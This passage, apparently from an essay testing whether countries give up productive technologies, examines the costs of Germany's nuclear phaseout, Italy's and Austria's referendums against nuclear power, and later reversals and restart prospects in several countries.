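| Avoided accident risk and waste | 53.2 million MWh | $3 per MWh | −0.2 |
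| Total (before rounding) | | | 12.2 |

Deaths make up more than 70 percent of the total cost, so the result depends on how many there were and what value the authors gave to each. They used $7.9 million per death, an estimate based on how much Germans would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. To estimate the number of deaths, they combined the plants' reported emissions with published estimates of the harm they do, many of them from an anti-coal campaign's report on Europe's largest coal plants. A separate method, based on readings from air-quality monitors near the plants, gave mortality costs of $4.3 billion, about half as much. The authors prefer the higher figure because it covers more pollutants and takes better account of how pollution travels. Both methods show a substantial toll, but the figure of 1,100 deaths is much less certain than the amount of coal burned.

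### From $12 billion to €3 billion

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) reissued the working paper in January with the same figures, including the estimated cost of $12 billion a year. The economics blog Marginal Revolution quoted that estimate in *Nuclear Energy Saves Lives* (2020), and the Toulouse School of Economics based a commentary on it, *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020). In the version published in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) put the cost much lower, at €3 to €8 billion a year.

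Part of the difference is the currency, since $12.2 billion was worth roughly €11 billion at 2017 exchange rates. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the journal version also covers two more years of data, up to 2019, and allows for the phaseout having sped up investment in renewables. A similar allowance in the working paper lowered its total to $10.4 billion. The value put on a life matters more. The working paper's total fell to $6.4 billion with the OECD's figure for Germany of about $3 million, which its authors considered far too low. Varying such assumptions probably accounts for most of the lower range. The value put on a life doesn't affect the number of deaths, so a lower total doesn't by itself mean that fewer people died.

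The revision did not change the main finding that coal and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power and that most of the harm came from air pollution. The lower range is better to cite because it is based on more data and does not depend on a single high value placed on a life.

### What the closures avoided

Closing a reactor removes the risk of an accident there and stops it producing waste. Published estimates put the cost of accident risk and waste at €1 to €4 per megawatt-hour. Even at ten times the working paper's value of $3, the benefit of avoiding them would be $2 billion a year.

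Because averages may be a poor guide to rare disasters, Jarvis and colleagues also calculated how likely an accident would have to be for the closures to be worth their cost. Assuming that the reactors would otherwise have closed ten years later, they put the cost of the phaseout at about $250 billion between 2011 and 2032. The highest estimate of the Fukushima accident's cost is about $750 billion, so the chance of an accident on that scale in Germany during those years would have to be at least one in three. They cite an estimated 50 percent chance of such an accident somewhere in the world every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 percent of the world's reactors, so its own chance would be about 1 percent at most. Even if the phaseout cost only €3 billion a year, the chance would have to be about one in ten.

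A government might reasonably pay extra to avoid a catastrophe, and a nuclear accident in a densely populated part of Germany could cost more than Fukushima, where the wind blew much of the fallout out to sea. But unless German reactors were far more dangerous than average, an accident would have to cost about ten times as much as Fukushima to justify even the lowest estimate of the phaseout's cost.

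The owners also saved about €8.5 billion by not refurbishing the 17 reactors, but the phaseout required new coal and gas plants, which cost $8 billion to $28 billion by the working paper's estimate. Together, these one-off sums could reduce the total cost of the phaseout slightly or raise it by up to $18 billion.

### Did the wind farms replace the reactors?

Supporters of the phaseout most often answer that renewables made up for the lost power. Fraunhofer ISE (2024), a German solar research institute, concluded a year after the last reactors closed that renewable power had replaced their output. It also found that fossil generation had fallen and electricity prices had returned to their 2021 level.

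The phaseout could still have had a large cost. If Germany would have built the same wind and solar farms anyway, each megawatt-hour from them could have displaced coal instead of nuclear power. The dispute is therefore about whether the phaseout made renewables grow faster. Some evidence suggests it did, since in 2011 the government raised its target for the renewable share of electricity in 2020 from 30 to 35 percent. The $10.4 billion estimate assumes that the phaseout caused all of that increase.

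Loiacono, Rizzo and Secomandi (2025), in *Nuclear phase-out can we catch up on CO2 emissions?*, used a synthetic control instead of modelling power plants. They compared Germany with a weighted mixture of other countries meant to approximate Germany without the phaseout. Germany's emissions from fossil fuels fell more slowly than the mixture's after the phaseout began, mainly because of coal, but the gap then narrowed and had closed by 2023. They attribute this to stronger growth in renewables. If the phaseout caused that growth, it raised emissions only temporarily, though that would not reverse the deaths of the 2010s. If Germany would have expanded renewables as fast with its reactors running, its emissions would have fallen below the mixture's, and the phaseout was still keeping them higher in 2023. The comparison can't distinguish between these possibilities.

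### Much larger estimates

Emblemsvåg estimates that Germany spent €696 billion on its *Energiewende*, or energy transition, between 2002 and 2022, and could have kept its existing reactors running for about €91 billion. By the same estimate, keeping them and building new ones would have cost €364 billion and cut the remaining emissions by 73 percent.

Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues at several Fraunhofer institutes found in *Critical response to the scientific article* that most of the difference comes from counting the same money twice. The €696 billion consists of €387 billion that investors spent on wind and solar plants and €309 billion in subsidies, but investors used the subsidies to pay for the plants. They compare this to a student whose car costs €300 a month, of which the parents pay €200. Emblemsvåg's method would put the cost of the car at €500 a month.

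The objection is sound, and correcting for it still leaves a difference of almost €300 billion. That difference compares buying wind and solar farms, many of which will run for years after 2022, with keeping nuclear plants that Germany had already paid for. Germany did both until 2011, so the difference isn't the cost of the phaseout either.

Núñez-Mujica and colleagues estimate that the phaseout had caused 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions and about 24,000 deaths by March 2026. An earlier preprint with some of the same authors, *The cost of Germany's nuclear power phase-out, Atomausstieg*, used hourly generation data and estimated 230 million tonnes and 5,800 deaths. Three more years of closed reactors explain only part of the gap. The larger estimate assumes that Germany's reactors would have kept producing as much as they did in 2010 and that coal replaced 98 percent of the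 lost output. But several of the oldest reactors would have closed by now even under Merkel's extension, and imports replaced about a fifth of the lost output in the model of Jarvis and colleagues. The smaller estimate is more credible, though it may also overstate how much coal an ageing fleet of reactors could have displaced.

### Prices after April 2023

Studies of the early years found small effects on prices. Jarvis and colleagues estimated that the closures raised the wholesale price by an average of $1.80 per megawatt-hour, or 3.9 percent. That comes to about $6 a year for a household that uses 3,500 kilowatt-hours. An older survey, *Germany’s Nuclear Phase Out*, which compared forecasts made in 2011 with outcomes up to 2013, also called the effects modest. It agrees with Jarvis and colleagues about the electricity market, but its overall verdict is milder, largely because it leaves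 out deaths from pollution.

Glynos and Scharf (2024), in *Postponing Germany's nuclear phase-out*, compared the decision during the energy crisis to keep the last three reactors open until mid-April 2023 with a scenario in which they closed on schedule. The extension lowered the average German electricity price by almost €9 per megawatt-hour and German emissions by 3.3 million tonnes, because the reactors replaced expensive gas and coal plants. The price effect was about five times that of the 2010s, although far fewer reactors were involved.

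In the month after the final closure, prices if anything fell. Clean Energy Wire's *Nuclear exit without notable effect on German power price in first month* reported that the deputy head of the Federal Network Agency, which regulates the grid, called the effect "extremely small" but said a real assessment would need one or two full years. A longer comparison of prices before and after has the same flaw as the comparison between 2010 and 2017. *Power play* (2026), a study of European electricity markets, notes that in 2023 Germany also had more wind power, lower demand and more imports, while French reactors were recovering from a bad year. Each of these would have lowered prices whether or not the last three German plants had closed.

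In *Cross-border impacts of nuclear phase-out policies on the European power system*, Vargas Aranda, Ramirez and colleagues (2026) modelled the effects of keeping 4,000 megawatts of reactors open in Germany and Belgium. They work at the CEA, the French atomic energy commission, which has an interest in the answer. In their model, keeping the reactors open would have cut European emissions by 16 million tonnes in 2030 and added €3 billion to the combined gains of producers and consumers. Almost half of the cut in emissions would have come in other countries, so a national phaseout can also raise emissions in neighbouring countries.

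### Who bore the cost

Germany closed productive plants and was worse off for it, even by the lowest estimate Jarvis and colleagues published. This refutes the broad claim that no country gives up a productive technology. It is much weaker evidence against the narrow claim that no country gives up a technology with overwhelming advantages and no substitute, because the cost of €3 to €8 billion was around 0.1 to 0.25 percent of Germany's economic output in 2017, and Germany could turn to coal, gas and imports immediately.

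The companies that owned the reactors lost about $1.6 billion a year in operating profit. The Toulouse School of Economics argues that they suffered little because they also owned coal plants, which earned more after the reactors closed. But all of Germany's coal and lignite plants together earned only about $0.7 billion in extra profit, and other companies owned some of them. Avoiding the tax on nuclear fuel offset more of the loss, since the tax would have taken much of what the reactors earned. Customers paid slightly higher prices.

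The phaseout most harmed the people who died early because they lived downwind of coal plants. Nobody could say which deaths it had caused, and in a 2015 survey 81 percent of Germans still supported it. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the risk of a nuclear accident, which is easy to picture, and underestimate the risk of polluted air. Unwillingness to pay poorly explains the public's choice, because Germans also backed renewable subsidies, which cost them €26 billion in 2017 and made up about a quarter of household electricity prices. For most of the 2010s, the phaseout was a real loss that few voters noticed, so its survival in those years is weak evidence of how much a society will knowingly give up. The energy crisis is better evidence, because the loss was then plain to everyone and the government still closed the last reactors after only a short delay.

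## Ending nuclear power by popular vote in Italy and Austria

Austrians and Italians voted directly on nuclear power, whereas Germans could influence nuclear policy only by choosing between parties, because Germany holds no national referendums on ordinary laws. In 1978 Austrians voted against opening a finished nuclear plant, and it has never run. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987 and again in 2011, but in September 2026 their parliament passed a law to prepare for new reactors.

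### What a vote can repeal

Under Article 75 of the Italian constitution, 500,000 voters or five regional councils can demand a national vote on repealing a law or part of one. The Constitutional Court first checks that the question is admissible, and tax laws, budgets and laws ratifying treaties are exempt. The repeal passes if more than half the electorate turns out and most valid votes favour it. People who want to keep a law therefore often have a better chance if they stay at home than if they vote no, so lopsided results are common.

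Voters can use this kind of referendum only to delete legal text. Giornale di Brescia's *Perché il nucleare può tornare dopo due referendum che hanno detto «no»* points out that they therefore cannot impose a permanent ban. To end nuclear power, they have to remove rules that the industry needs and then rely on governments not to replace them.

In a 1993 judgment that Imarisio (2013) quotes in *Referendum elettorale e reviviscenza*, the Constitutional Court held that parliament can still legislate on the subject of a referendum as long as it does not revive the repealed rules. The court first struck down a law on this ground in *Sentenza n. 199/2012* (2012). In June 2011 Italians had voted to repeal rules on private companies' role in local public services, and two months later the government brought back much the same rules by decree. Ferri, in *Abrogazione popolare e vincolo per il legislatore*,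 reads the judgment as banning such revivals until the political situation or the facts change. The ban has no fixed end date, so judges have to decide when enough has changed.

Austrian citizens cannot call a binding vote of this kind. Parliament may put a bill it has passed to the voters, and the bill then becomes law only if a simple majority approves, whatever the turnout. In Switzerland, opponents of new reactors forced a vote in October 2026 with 78,922 valid signatures, as TicinoNews' *Nuove centrali nucleari, referendum riuscito* (2026) reported. In Taiwan, a 2025 proposal to restart a reactor won most of the votes but fell short of the required share of the electorate.

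### Three technical questions

Italy voted on 8 and 9 November 1987, eighteen months after the Chernobyl accident led officials to warn people against fresh milk and leafy vegetables. Voters decided whether to repeal provisions on the procedure for choosing sites, payments to local authorities that accepted a plant, and the right of Enel, the state electricity company, to take part in nuclear plants abroad. They did not vote directly on whether the country should have reactors. Turnout was just over 65 percent, and the votes for repeal were 80.57, 79.71 and 71.86 percent respectively.

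The repeal made new plants harder to site and ended the reward local councils received for accepting them, but Enel could legally have kept using its existing plants. The government ended nuclear power by treating the result as a rejection of the technology. It suspended new projects and turned the site of two unfinished reactors at Montalto di Castro, north of Rome, into an oil and gas plant. The Latina plant closed within weeks of the vote, and in 1990 the government ordered the permanent closure of the last two, Caorso and Trino Vercellese, which had stopped generating in 1986 and 1987. The fourth plant, Garigliano, had been idle since 1978, so the referendum did not cause its closure.

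Caorso was by far the largest of Italy's four reactors and had been in commercial service for less than ten years when it stopped. Its closure is good evidence that a country will give up a working plant. But the four reactors had never supplied more than about 5 percent of Italy's electricity, so the voters were not risking much.

### The plan of 2008 and the vote of 2011

Silvio Berlusconi's government, elected in 2008, called the exit a terrible mistake that had cost more than €50 billion. AI Impacts converts this into €1.8 billion a year, although spreading it over the 21 years from 1987 to 2008 would give about €2.4 billion. Either figure is between 0.1 and 0.15 percent of Italy's economic output in 2008, similar to the lowest estimates for Germany. The €50 billion estimate came from ministers who wanted to build reactors, so it is more likely to be too high than too low.

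Italy's government aimed to get a quarter of the country's electricity from nuclear power. Enel and the French company EDF agreed in 2009 to build at least four large reactors, and parliament passed an enabling law the same year. Opponents then collected signatures for a repeal referendum, and the Constitutional Court had approved their question for the ballot when the Fukushima accident happened in March 2011.

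With a referendum due in June, the government announced a moratorium of at least a year and then rewrote the law to suspend its nuclear programme. Berlusconi acknowledged that the aim was to avoid a vote that would have ruled out nuclear power for many years. But the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest ordinary court, applied the referendum question to the rewritten law, and the Constitutional Court let the vote go ahead.

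In Italy's referendum on 12 and 13 June 2011, 94.05 percent of valid votes favoured repeal on a turnout of 54.79 percent. The 25.6 million votes for repeal came from about half of eligible voters, which is a better measure of the result than the 94 percent. Three other questions on the same ballot, two about water and one about legal protection for ministers, also helped raise turnout. That mattered because no Italian referendum since 1995 had reached the required turnout.

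The Fukushima accident changed Italian policy through a referendum process that was already under way, as it changed German policy through a state election that was already scheduled. Without the accident, the repeal would probably still have won most of the votes cast, since its opponents had good reason to stay at home, but turnout might well have been too low for the result to count.

### Gas, oil and French reactors

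Italy at first replaced its reactors mainly with imports and oil, which generated almost half of its electricity in 1990. Gas replaced oil over the next two decades and has supplied 40 to 50 percent of Italian generation in recent years. The phaseout does not explain all of this, because the reactors had been such a small part of the system. Its larger effect was to stop the nuclear programme that might have limited the growth of gas.

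Italy also imports a net 50 million or so megawatt-hours of electricity a year, roughly a sixth of what it uses. Most of this comes through France, which gets most of its electricity from reactors, and Switzerland, which gets about a third. If only two-fifths of the imports were nuclear, Italy would be using about 20 million megawatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year, more than twice what its own plants generated in their best year. ABC News' *Italy's parliament paves the way for a return to nuclear energy* (2026) calls Italy one of Europe's largest consumers of electricity from its neighbours' reactors.

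Italy has therefore given up building and running reactors, but it still uses nuclear electricity. This makes it a weaker counterexample to the inevitability claim than the referendum results alone would imply. Its consumers kept much of the benefit, while the country lost the plants, the jobs and control over the supply. The refusal also depended on other countries continuing to run reactors. Even the ban on foreign ventures did not last. A 2004 energy law made them possible again, and two years later Enel bought control of the company that runs Slovakia's reactors.

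### The law of 2026

Giorgia Meloni's government tried again to bring back nuclear power after Russia's invasion of Ukraine drove up the price of gas. The Chamber of Deputies passed its bill on 4 June 2026 by 155 votes to 86, with eight abstentions, and the Senate on 23 September by 81 to 51, with seven. It is an enabling law, which sets principles and leaves the detailed rules to the government. Pagella Politica's *Che cosa prevede la nuova legge sul nucleare approvata al Senato* (2026) stresses that the law does not authorise any reactor or specify where one could be built. The government has 12 months to issue decrees on licensing, safety, fuel, waste and the choice of sites, and, according to Teleborsa's *Nucleare, il Senato approva in via definitiva il ddl delega*, another 24 months to correct them.

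The Italian government wants small modular reactors, which typically generate up to 300 megawatts and which manufacturers hope to build largely in factories. Il Post's *Il parlamento ha approvato una legge delega sul nucleare* (2026) reports that the law excludes large conventional plants. Pagella Politica describes a looser rule that requires the government to consider the most advanced technology when it decides what to allow. The difference could matter in court, because a law limited to a different kind of reactor looks less like a revival of what voters repealed in 2011.

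Paolo Maddalena, a former judge of the Constitutional Court, nevertheless argues in *Perché la nuova legge delega sul nucleare contrasta coi referendum passati* (2026) that the law conflicts with both votes. His view has some support, because the law compensates areas that host a plant, and Italians voted in 1987 to abolish payments to local authorities. But 39 years have passed since that vote and 15 since Fukushima, gas has become a security problem, and the government is proposing a different technology. On Ferri's reading, such changes free parliament to act, so the law would probably survive a challenge.

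Opinion has shifted too. In a 2021 poll cited in *Italy's Senate approves a return to nuclear power* (World Nuclear News, 2026), a third of Italians favoured reconsidering nuclear energy. In June 2026, a poll by another firm found about 55 percent support for next-generation plants, strongest among people too young to remember Chernobyl. The two polls asked different questions, so the rise may be smaller than it looks.

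The minister responsible, Gilberto Pichetto Fratin, has said the first plants could start in 2033 or 2034, but the law sets no such deadline. Nuward, EDF's small-reactor subsidiary, and its Italian partners aim for a first Italian unit by 2035. No commercial small reactor operates at scale in Europe, and industry estimates put the cost of a 300-megawatt unit at €3 billion to €6 billion, excluding grid connections. That is about $12,000 to $23,000 per kilowatt. In 2020, Lazard estimated $7,675 to $12,500 per kilowatt for large American reactors, which utilities already found too expensive to build.

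Much of the critics' case concerns these costs. Angelo Bonelli, a leader of the Greens, objects in Vinciguerra's *Sì Nucleare, approvato il ddl a 40 anni dal referendum* (2026) that the plants would be extremely expensive and would not lower today's electricity bills. Greenpeace, Legambiente, WWF and Kyoto Club called the law an empty box full of false promises. Michele Governatori of ECCO, a climate think tank, told the Associated Press that he welcomed a legal framework but expected it to show that private investors have little interest.

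Italy has to deal with nuclear waste whether or not it builds new plants. It still keeps the waste from its old reactors in temporary storage because none of the places that the authorities judged suitable for a national repository has agreed to take it. After failing for decades to find one waste site, Italy will have trouble finding several reactor sites, and local opponents will have the most leverage over siting.

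By early December 2026 the government had issued no decrees. Pichetto Fratin had promised drafts by the end of the year, according to Radiocor's *Nucleare*, although the mandate runs until October 2027. On 2 December he told the Chamber that his ministry was still finishing the drafts and that talks with other departments would begin that month, Radiocor reported. The regions must also give an opinion, and he has warned that this could take time.

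No one appears to have started collecting signatures against the law either, though in June the former environment minister Alfonso Pecoraro Scanio called for a new referendum, according to Italpress' *Pecoraro Scanio "A 15 anni dalla vittoria nuovo referendum contro nucleare"* (2026). The delay is probably due to Italian law, which does not accept referendum requests in the last year of a parliament or in the six months after a general election is called. The present parliament's term ends in October 2027. The current minister expects a vote in 2028 or 2029, according to the aggregator Zazoom's *Nucleare Pichetto* (2026). Berlusconi's programme also had an enabling law and a decree, but no chosen site, when voters ended it.

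### Zwentendorf

Austria's only nuclear power plant stands at Zwentendorf, on the Danube about 40 kilometres from Vienna. Construction began in 1972 and was complete by 1978, but by then a movement had formed to oppose the plant. Bruno Kreisky, the Social Democratic chancellor, wanted to open it without taking sole responsibility. His party passed a bill to allow nuclear power and put it to the voters, confident of winning.

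On 5 November 1978, Austrian voters rejected the plant by 50.47 to 49.53 percent on a turnout of about 64 percent. The margin was about 30,000 votes, so the plant would have opened if about 15,000 people had switched sides. Kreisky had hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave supporters of the conservative People's Party a reason to vote no even if they liked nuclear power. He stayed in office and won his largest majority the following year. Because the vote was so close and so tied to Kreisky's future, it is weak evidence of how firmly Austrians opposed nuclear power at the time.

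The Austrian vote only prevented a bill from becoming law. Parliament created the ban in December 1978, with an act that forbade building nuclear power stations or opening existing ones. The owners kept the Zwentendorf plant ready to start for the next seven years, hoping parliament would lift the ban. The last serious attempt to do so failed in March 1985, thirteen months before the Chernobyl accident, because its supporters could not get the two-thirds majority that the parties had agreed to require. The owners then began to dispose of the plant. In 1999 parliament wrote the ban into a constitutional law.

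Austria had never generated nuclear power, so it did not phase out a technology in use, but unlike Denmark and Ireland it had paid for a plant that was ready to run. At 692 megawatts and a capacity factor of 80 percent, Zwentendorf would have generated about 4.8 million megawatt-hours a year, more than a tenth of Austria's electricity use at the time. Building and maintaining it cost about €1 billion in today's currency. With construction already paid for, the plant would have been cheap to run, so giving it up was a real loss. Austria replaced it in part with a coal-fired plant a few kilometres away at Dürnrohr, which used transmission lines intended for Zwentendorf and burned coal until 2019.

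Austria imports electricity too, some of it from countries with reactors, such as the Czech Republic. Its suppliers must document the origin of all the electricity they sell, using certificates that they can buy separately from the power. A supplier can therefore report that none of its electricity is nuclear, even though reactors across the border feed the same grid.

### Why Austria's refusal held

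For its first 21 years, Austria's nuclear ban was an ordinary law, protected more by agreement among the parties than by its legal status. By the time parliament moved it into the constitution, no large party wanted nuclear power. Removing the explicit ban now takes a two-thirds majority, whereas an Italian repeal leaves a gap that a simple majority in parliament can later fill. The constitutional law would slow down a future Austrian government that changed its mind, but it does not explain why no government has done so.

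The substitutes each country has for nuclear power explain more. Hydropower generates about 60 percent of Austria's electricity, so a jump in gas prices hurts without calling the whole system into question. Italy relies on gas for nearly half of its generation, and both of its attempts to return to nuclear power came when fuel prices were high. Meloni defended the 2026 law as a way to reduce dependence on foreign countries and exposure to international crises.

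Austria and Italy also differ in who would gain from a return to nuclear power. After 1985 Austria had almost no nuclear industry, and its parties came to agree in opposing the Czech reactors at Temelín, near the border. In Italy the engineering company Ansaldo kept its nuclear business, Enel ran reactors abroad, and the reactor developer Newcleo now has large operations in the country. These firms could profit from a return, much like the Japanese manufacturers that kept lobbying when their German counterparts had left the business. Italy's parties also remained divided, so a change of government could reopen the question.

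Italy's phaseout has outlasted many changes of government. The energy crisis of 2022 led to a legal framework for nuclear power, but no new reactor has been built. If the first plant opens in 2033, as the minister hopes, Italy will have gone 46 years without generating its own nuclear power, longer than many reactors were designed to run.

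## Why some nuclear phaseouts were undone

Italy's law of 2026 is part of a wider return to nuclear power. Sweden, Belgium and South Korea have dropped their phaseouts, and Spain, Switzerland and Taiwan have taken steps to do the same. Japan never passed a phaseout law, but it took all its reactors offline for safety checks after Fukushima and generated no nuclear power for almost two years from September 2013. It has since restarted some of the reactors.

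| Country | Decision | Reactors closed | Turn back | Main reasons given | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | 1980, to end by 2010 | 2 of 12 | 2010, new reactors allowed | Climate, secure supply | Six left; four others closed for commercial reasons |
| Belgium | 2003, to end by 2025 | 5 of 7 | 2022, two reactors extended; 2025, law repealed | Gas prices, secure supply | Two left, with permission to run until 2035 |
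| Switzerland | 2017, ban on new reactors only | None (one owner closed a reactor by choice) | 2026, parliament voted to lift the ban | Secure supply | Ban in force until a popular vote |
| South Korea | 2017, no new reactors or longer licences | 1 early | 2022 | Secure supply, exports, climate | Phaseout over, new reactors under construction |
| Spain | 2019, to end by 2035 | None | August 2026, one plant extended | Price spikes caused by war | Plan still stands; winners of the November election promise repeal |
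| Taiwan | 2016, to end by 2025 | 6 of 6 | November 2026, referendum | Secure supply, prices, demand from industry | No reactor running; regulator has reviewed the restart plan, but a restart still needs safety approvals |
| Japan | No law; a 2012 plan to end in the 2030s | 21 of 54, including those wrecked at Fukushima | 2014 | Cost of imported fuel | About 14 reactors back in operation |

### Distant closing dates

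A government that sets a closing date twenty years away pleases opponents of nuclear power immediately but leaves its successors to deal with the lost electricity and jobs. In the meantime the plants keep running, and their owners and workers have good reason to ask for more time.

Sweden is the extreme case. In a referendum in March 1980, all three options meant giving up nuclear power eventually. Sweden had six reactors in operation. Parliament set 2010 as the end date but let the utilities finish six more, which doubled the fleet within about five years of the vote. In 1997 the main parties behind the policy dropped the date. Only the two reactors at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen, closed because of the phaseout. In June 2010 parliament voted 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors with new ones.

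Belgium's 2003 phaseout law limited each reactor to 40 years, so the first closures were twelve years away. The Green parties that had pushed for it lost most of their seats at an election four months later. Later governments gave the three oldest reactors ten more years. In March 2022, three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, a coalition that included the Greens agreed to keep the two newest running until 2035, and in May 2025 parliament repealed the law. Two more reactors still closed that autumn because Engie, their owner, did not want to keep running them.

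South Korea's phaseout had the most distant end date. In 2017, President Moon Jae-in ruled out new reactors and licence extensions, so the last reactor would have run into the 2080s. His successor, Yoon Suk-yeol, dropped the policy in 2022, after only one reactor, Wolsong 1, had closed early because of it.

In 2017, Swiss voters banned new reactors but let the existing ones run for as long as the regulator considers them safe. Such a ban has little effect if nobody wants to build. The National Council, the lower house, has now voted to lift it, but Blunschi reports in *Selbst die Strombranche hat wenig Verständnis für die AKW-Debatte* that Switzerland's power companies are investing in renewables rather than new reactors. The popular vote that opponents have forced may therefore change less than either side expects.

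In 2019 Spain planned to close four of its seven reactors by the end of 2030 and the other three by 2035. Almaraz 1 was to close first, in October 2027, and Almaraz 2 a year later. Together they supply about 7 percent of the country's electricity. Their owners had accepted the timetable, but in October 2025 they asked to run both until June 2030. The government agreed in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Government approves extended operation of Almaraz plant* (2026). The ministry cited the wars in the Middle East and Ukraine and the risk of price spikes, and said the last reactor would still close in 2035. Pedro Sánchez was prime minister both when the plan was made and when the extension was approved, so Spain delayed part of its phaseout before an opponent of the policy had come to power.

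Sánchez then lost the 29 November election. The conservative People's Party (PP) and the far-right Vox won 184 of the 350 seats in the provisional count, according to ECOticias' *PP y Vox suman 184 escaños en el escrutinio provisional* (2026). Both promise to repeal the closure timetable, and the PP has pledged to process extensions for all five plants within a hundred days. Neither party has estimated how much this would lower electricity bills. By early December they had not yet formed a government, so the 2019 plan remained in force, with its first closures postponed.

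### Closed reactors that can reopen

A closed reactor can restart years later if its owner has kept it intact, as happened in Armenia and Japan, though neither country had passed a law to end nuclear power. Armenia shut its two reactors in 1989 after an earthquake and restarted one in 1995, when war and a blockade had left homes with an hour or two of electricity a day. In Japan, the owners kept many idle reactors licensed and maintained, and Onagawa 2 restarted in 2024 after more than 13 years offline.

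Taiwan is testing whether this also holds after a phaseout. The Democratic Progressive Party (DPP), which has opposed nuclear power since it was founded in 1986, won the presidency in 2016 and wrote a nuclear exit into the Electricity Act. Voters struck out that provision in a 2018 referendum, but the government still let each reactor's 40-year licence run out. In May 2025, days before the last reactor closed, the opposition majority in the legislature raised the maximum reactor life to 60 years. The change could not keep the Maanshan plant running, but it gave Taipower, the state utility, a legal way to apply for a restart.

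Taipower submitted a restart plan for the Maanshan nuclear plant in March 2026, and the regulator had finished reviewing it by late September, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan regulator completes review of restart plan* (2026). On 28 November, about 62 percent of voters backed nuclear power in a referendum, and the 7.4 million votes in favour exceeded the required 5 million. The question was about using nuclear power "to revitalise the economy", which probably helped. The result does not repeal the remaining phaseout provisions or authorise a restart, which still needs safety approvals, according to World Nuclear News' *Taiwan votes in favour of return to nuclear energy* (2026). The Cabinet said it respected the result and would keep expanding renewables.

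Even within Taiwan, a plant's age and how far it has been dismantled affect whether it can restart. In 2025, Taipower concluded that the Maanshan and Kuosheng plants might run again, but ruled out restarting Chinshan, the oldest, where it had already removed important equipment.

American companies closed thirteen reactors between 2013 and 2022, mostly because cheap gas had made them unprofitable. By the end of 2025, three of the last to close had restart projects. These projects show what a restart requires, though they don't reverse a phaseout. Three Mile Island 1 in Pennsylvania, the undamaged neighbour of the reactor that melted down in 1979, closed in 2019. Its owner, Constellation, announced in 2024 that it would spend $1.6 billion to reopen it, after Microsoft agreed to buy the output for 20 years to match the consumption of its data centres. Google made a similar deal in 2025 for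 Duane Arnold in Iowa, which closed in 2020. The third, Palisades in Michigan, has a federal loan of up to $1.5 billion and sells its power mainly to rural cooperatives.

American rules give owners up to 60 years to finish dismantling a nuclear plant, and the owner of Three Mile Island 1 had planned to leave most of the work until the 2070s. Dismantling a plant sooner makes it harder to restart. The company Holtec bought Indian Point, near New York City, in 2021, after a settlement with the state had led to its closure, and started dismantling it at once, so a restart would have required rebuilding it. A year later Holtec bought Palisades for the same purpose, but soon decided to restart it instead, and in 2025 it got federal permission to return the plant to operating status.

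### Germany after the last closure

German owners don't have 60 years to dismantle a closed plant. The Atomic Energy Act requires them to do it without delay, so they must start once they have a permit. The last three reactors closed in April 2023, and the authorities had issued dismantling permits for all three by September 2024, according to the Bundestag's *Bundesregierung äußert sich zum Stand des AKW-Rückbaus* (2026).

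While in opposition, the CDU and its Bavarian sister party, the CSU, asked the Bundestag to halt dismantling at these three plants until a newly elected government could decide whether to restart them, Regensburger Nachrichten reported. The governing parties and the Left voted the motion down in 2024, according to heise's *Bundestag*. When the CDU's Friedrich Merz became chancellor in May 2025, in a coalition with the SPD, dismantling had been under way for up to two years. Merz calls the exit a mistake but thinks it is irreversible. Germany had kept some coal plants in reserve, however, and could bring them back when gas ran short in 2022.

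*Stopp des Rückbaus und anschließende Wiederinbetriebnahme der Kernkraftwerke* (Landtag von Baden-Württemberg, 2026), which contains a reply by the state's environment ministry, gives the fullest account of what remains of the closed plants. At Neckarwestheim II, one of Germany's last three reactors, workers are removing the main coolant pipes and pumps, which carried heat away from the reactor. Philippsburg 2, which closed at the end of 2019, no longer has its cooling towers. A converter station that brings in wind power from northern Germany now stands on the site, and the owner, EnBW, is building one of the country's largest batteries there. The operator of Isar is considering fusion, and the state of Hesse supports a plan for laser fusion research at Biblis.

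EnBW considers a return unprofitable and the dismantling practically irreversible. The ministry concludes that even a change in the law would not bring the plants back, and it rejects both forcing an operator to run them and covering the losses with public money. Neither is neutral, since the minister who signed the ministry's reply belongs to the Greens and the state owns almost half of EnBW. But EnBW would profit if its reactors could earn money again, so its lack of interest is better evidence than the minister's.

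Germany's far-right AfD has pressed for a nuclear restart throughout 2026. In a motion of 17 March, *Wieder in die Kernkraft einsteigen und strategische Fehler korrigieren*, Schmidt, Kraft and colleagues (2026) asked the government to stop all dismantling, restart the last three reactors and Brokdorf, and look into rebuilding four others. They contrasted Germany with Japan, where they counted 14 reactors in operation, and cited a poll in which a majority favoured returning to nuclear power. The economics committee rejected the motion on 6 May, with every party except the AfD voting against it.

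*Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Wirtschaft und Energie* (Koller and Cezanne, 2026) summarises the objections, which were mostly practical. The CDU and CSU called the debate window dressing because the dismantling had gone too far for a quick return. The SPD accepted that the war with Iran had changed the energy situation, but said that a restart would take too long to help and that uranium would bring new dependence on Russia. Only the Left defended the exit mainly as the right decision. The vote is weak evidence of what the CDU would do with intact reactors, since the party refuses to cooperate with the AfD and governs with the SPD. In April, Jens Spahn, who leads the CDU and CSU in parliament, had himself raised the idea of rebuilding closed plants.

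### The cost of a German restart

In June 2026, former heads of Germany's Emsland, Biblis and Philippsburg plants and other nuclear experts wrote to Chancellor Friedrich Merz that the recently closed reactors could run again. World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026) reports that they asked the government to suspend dismantling, amend the Atomic Energy Act and create incentives for investors. They conceded that the current operators have no interest in a restart, which they blamed on the legal separation of power plants from grids. Under that separation, they argued, customers pay the grid costs and a plant's owner gains nothing by lowering them. They wrote that only nuclear law holds back other investors.

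Their technical case rests on a report by the consultancy Radiant Energy Group and Nuklearia, a pro-nuclear association, which finds that up to 14 reactors could return. The AfD's motion in Baden-Württemberg quotes its figures for two of them:

| | Neckarwestheim II | Philippsburg 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | April 2023 | End of 2019 |
| Cost of rebuilding | €1.7 billion | €4.4 billion |
| Time needed | 47 months | 63 months |
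| Expected output per year | 10.3 million MWh | 11.5 million MWh |
| Cost of electricity per MWh | €38 to €42 | €55 to €66 |

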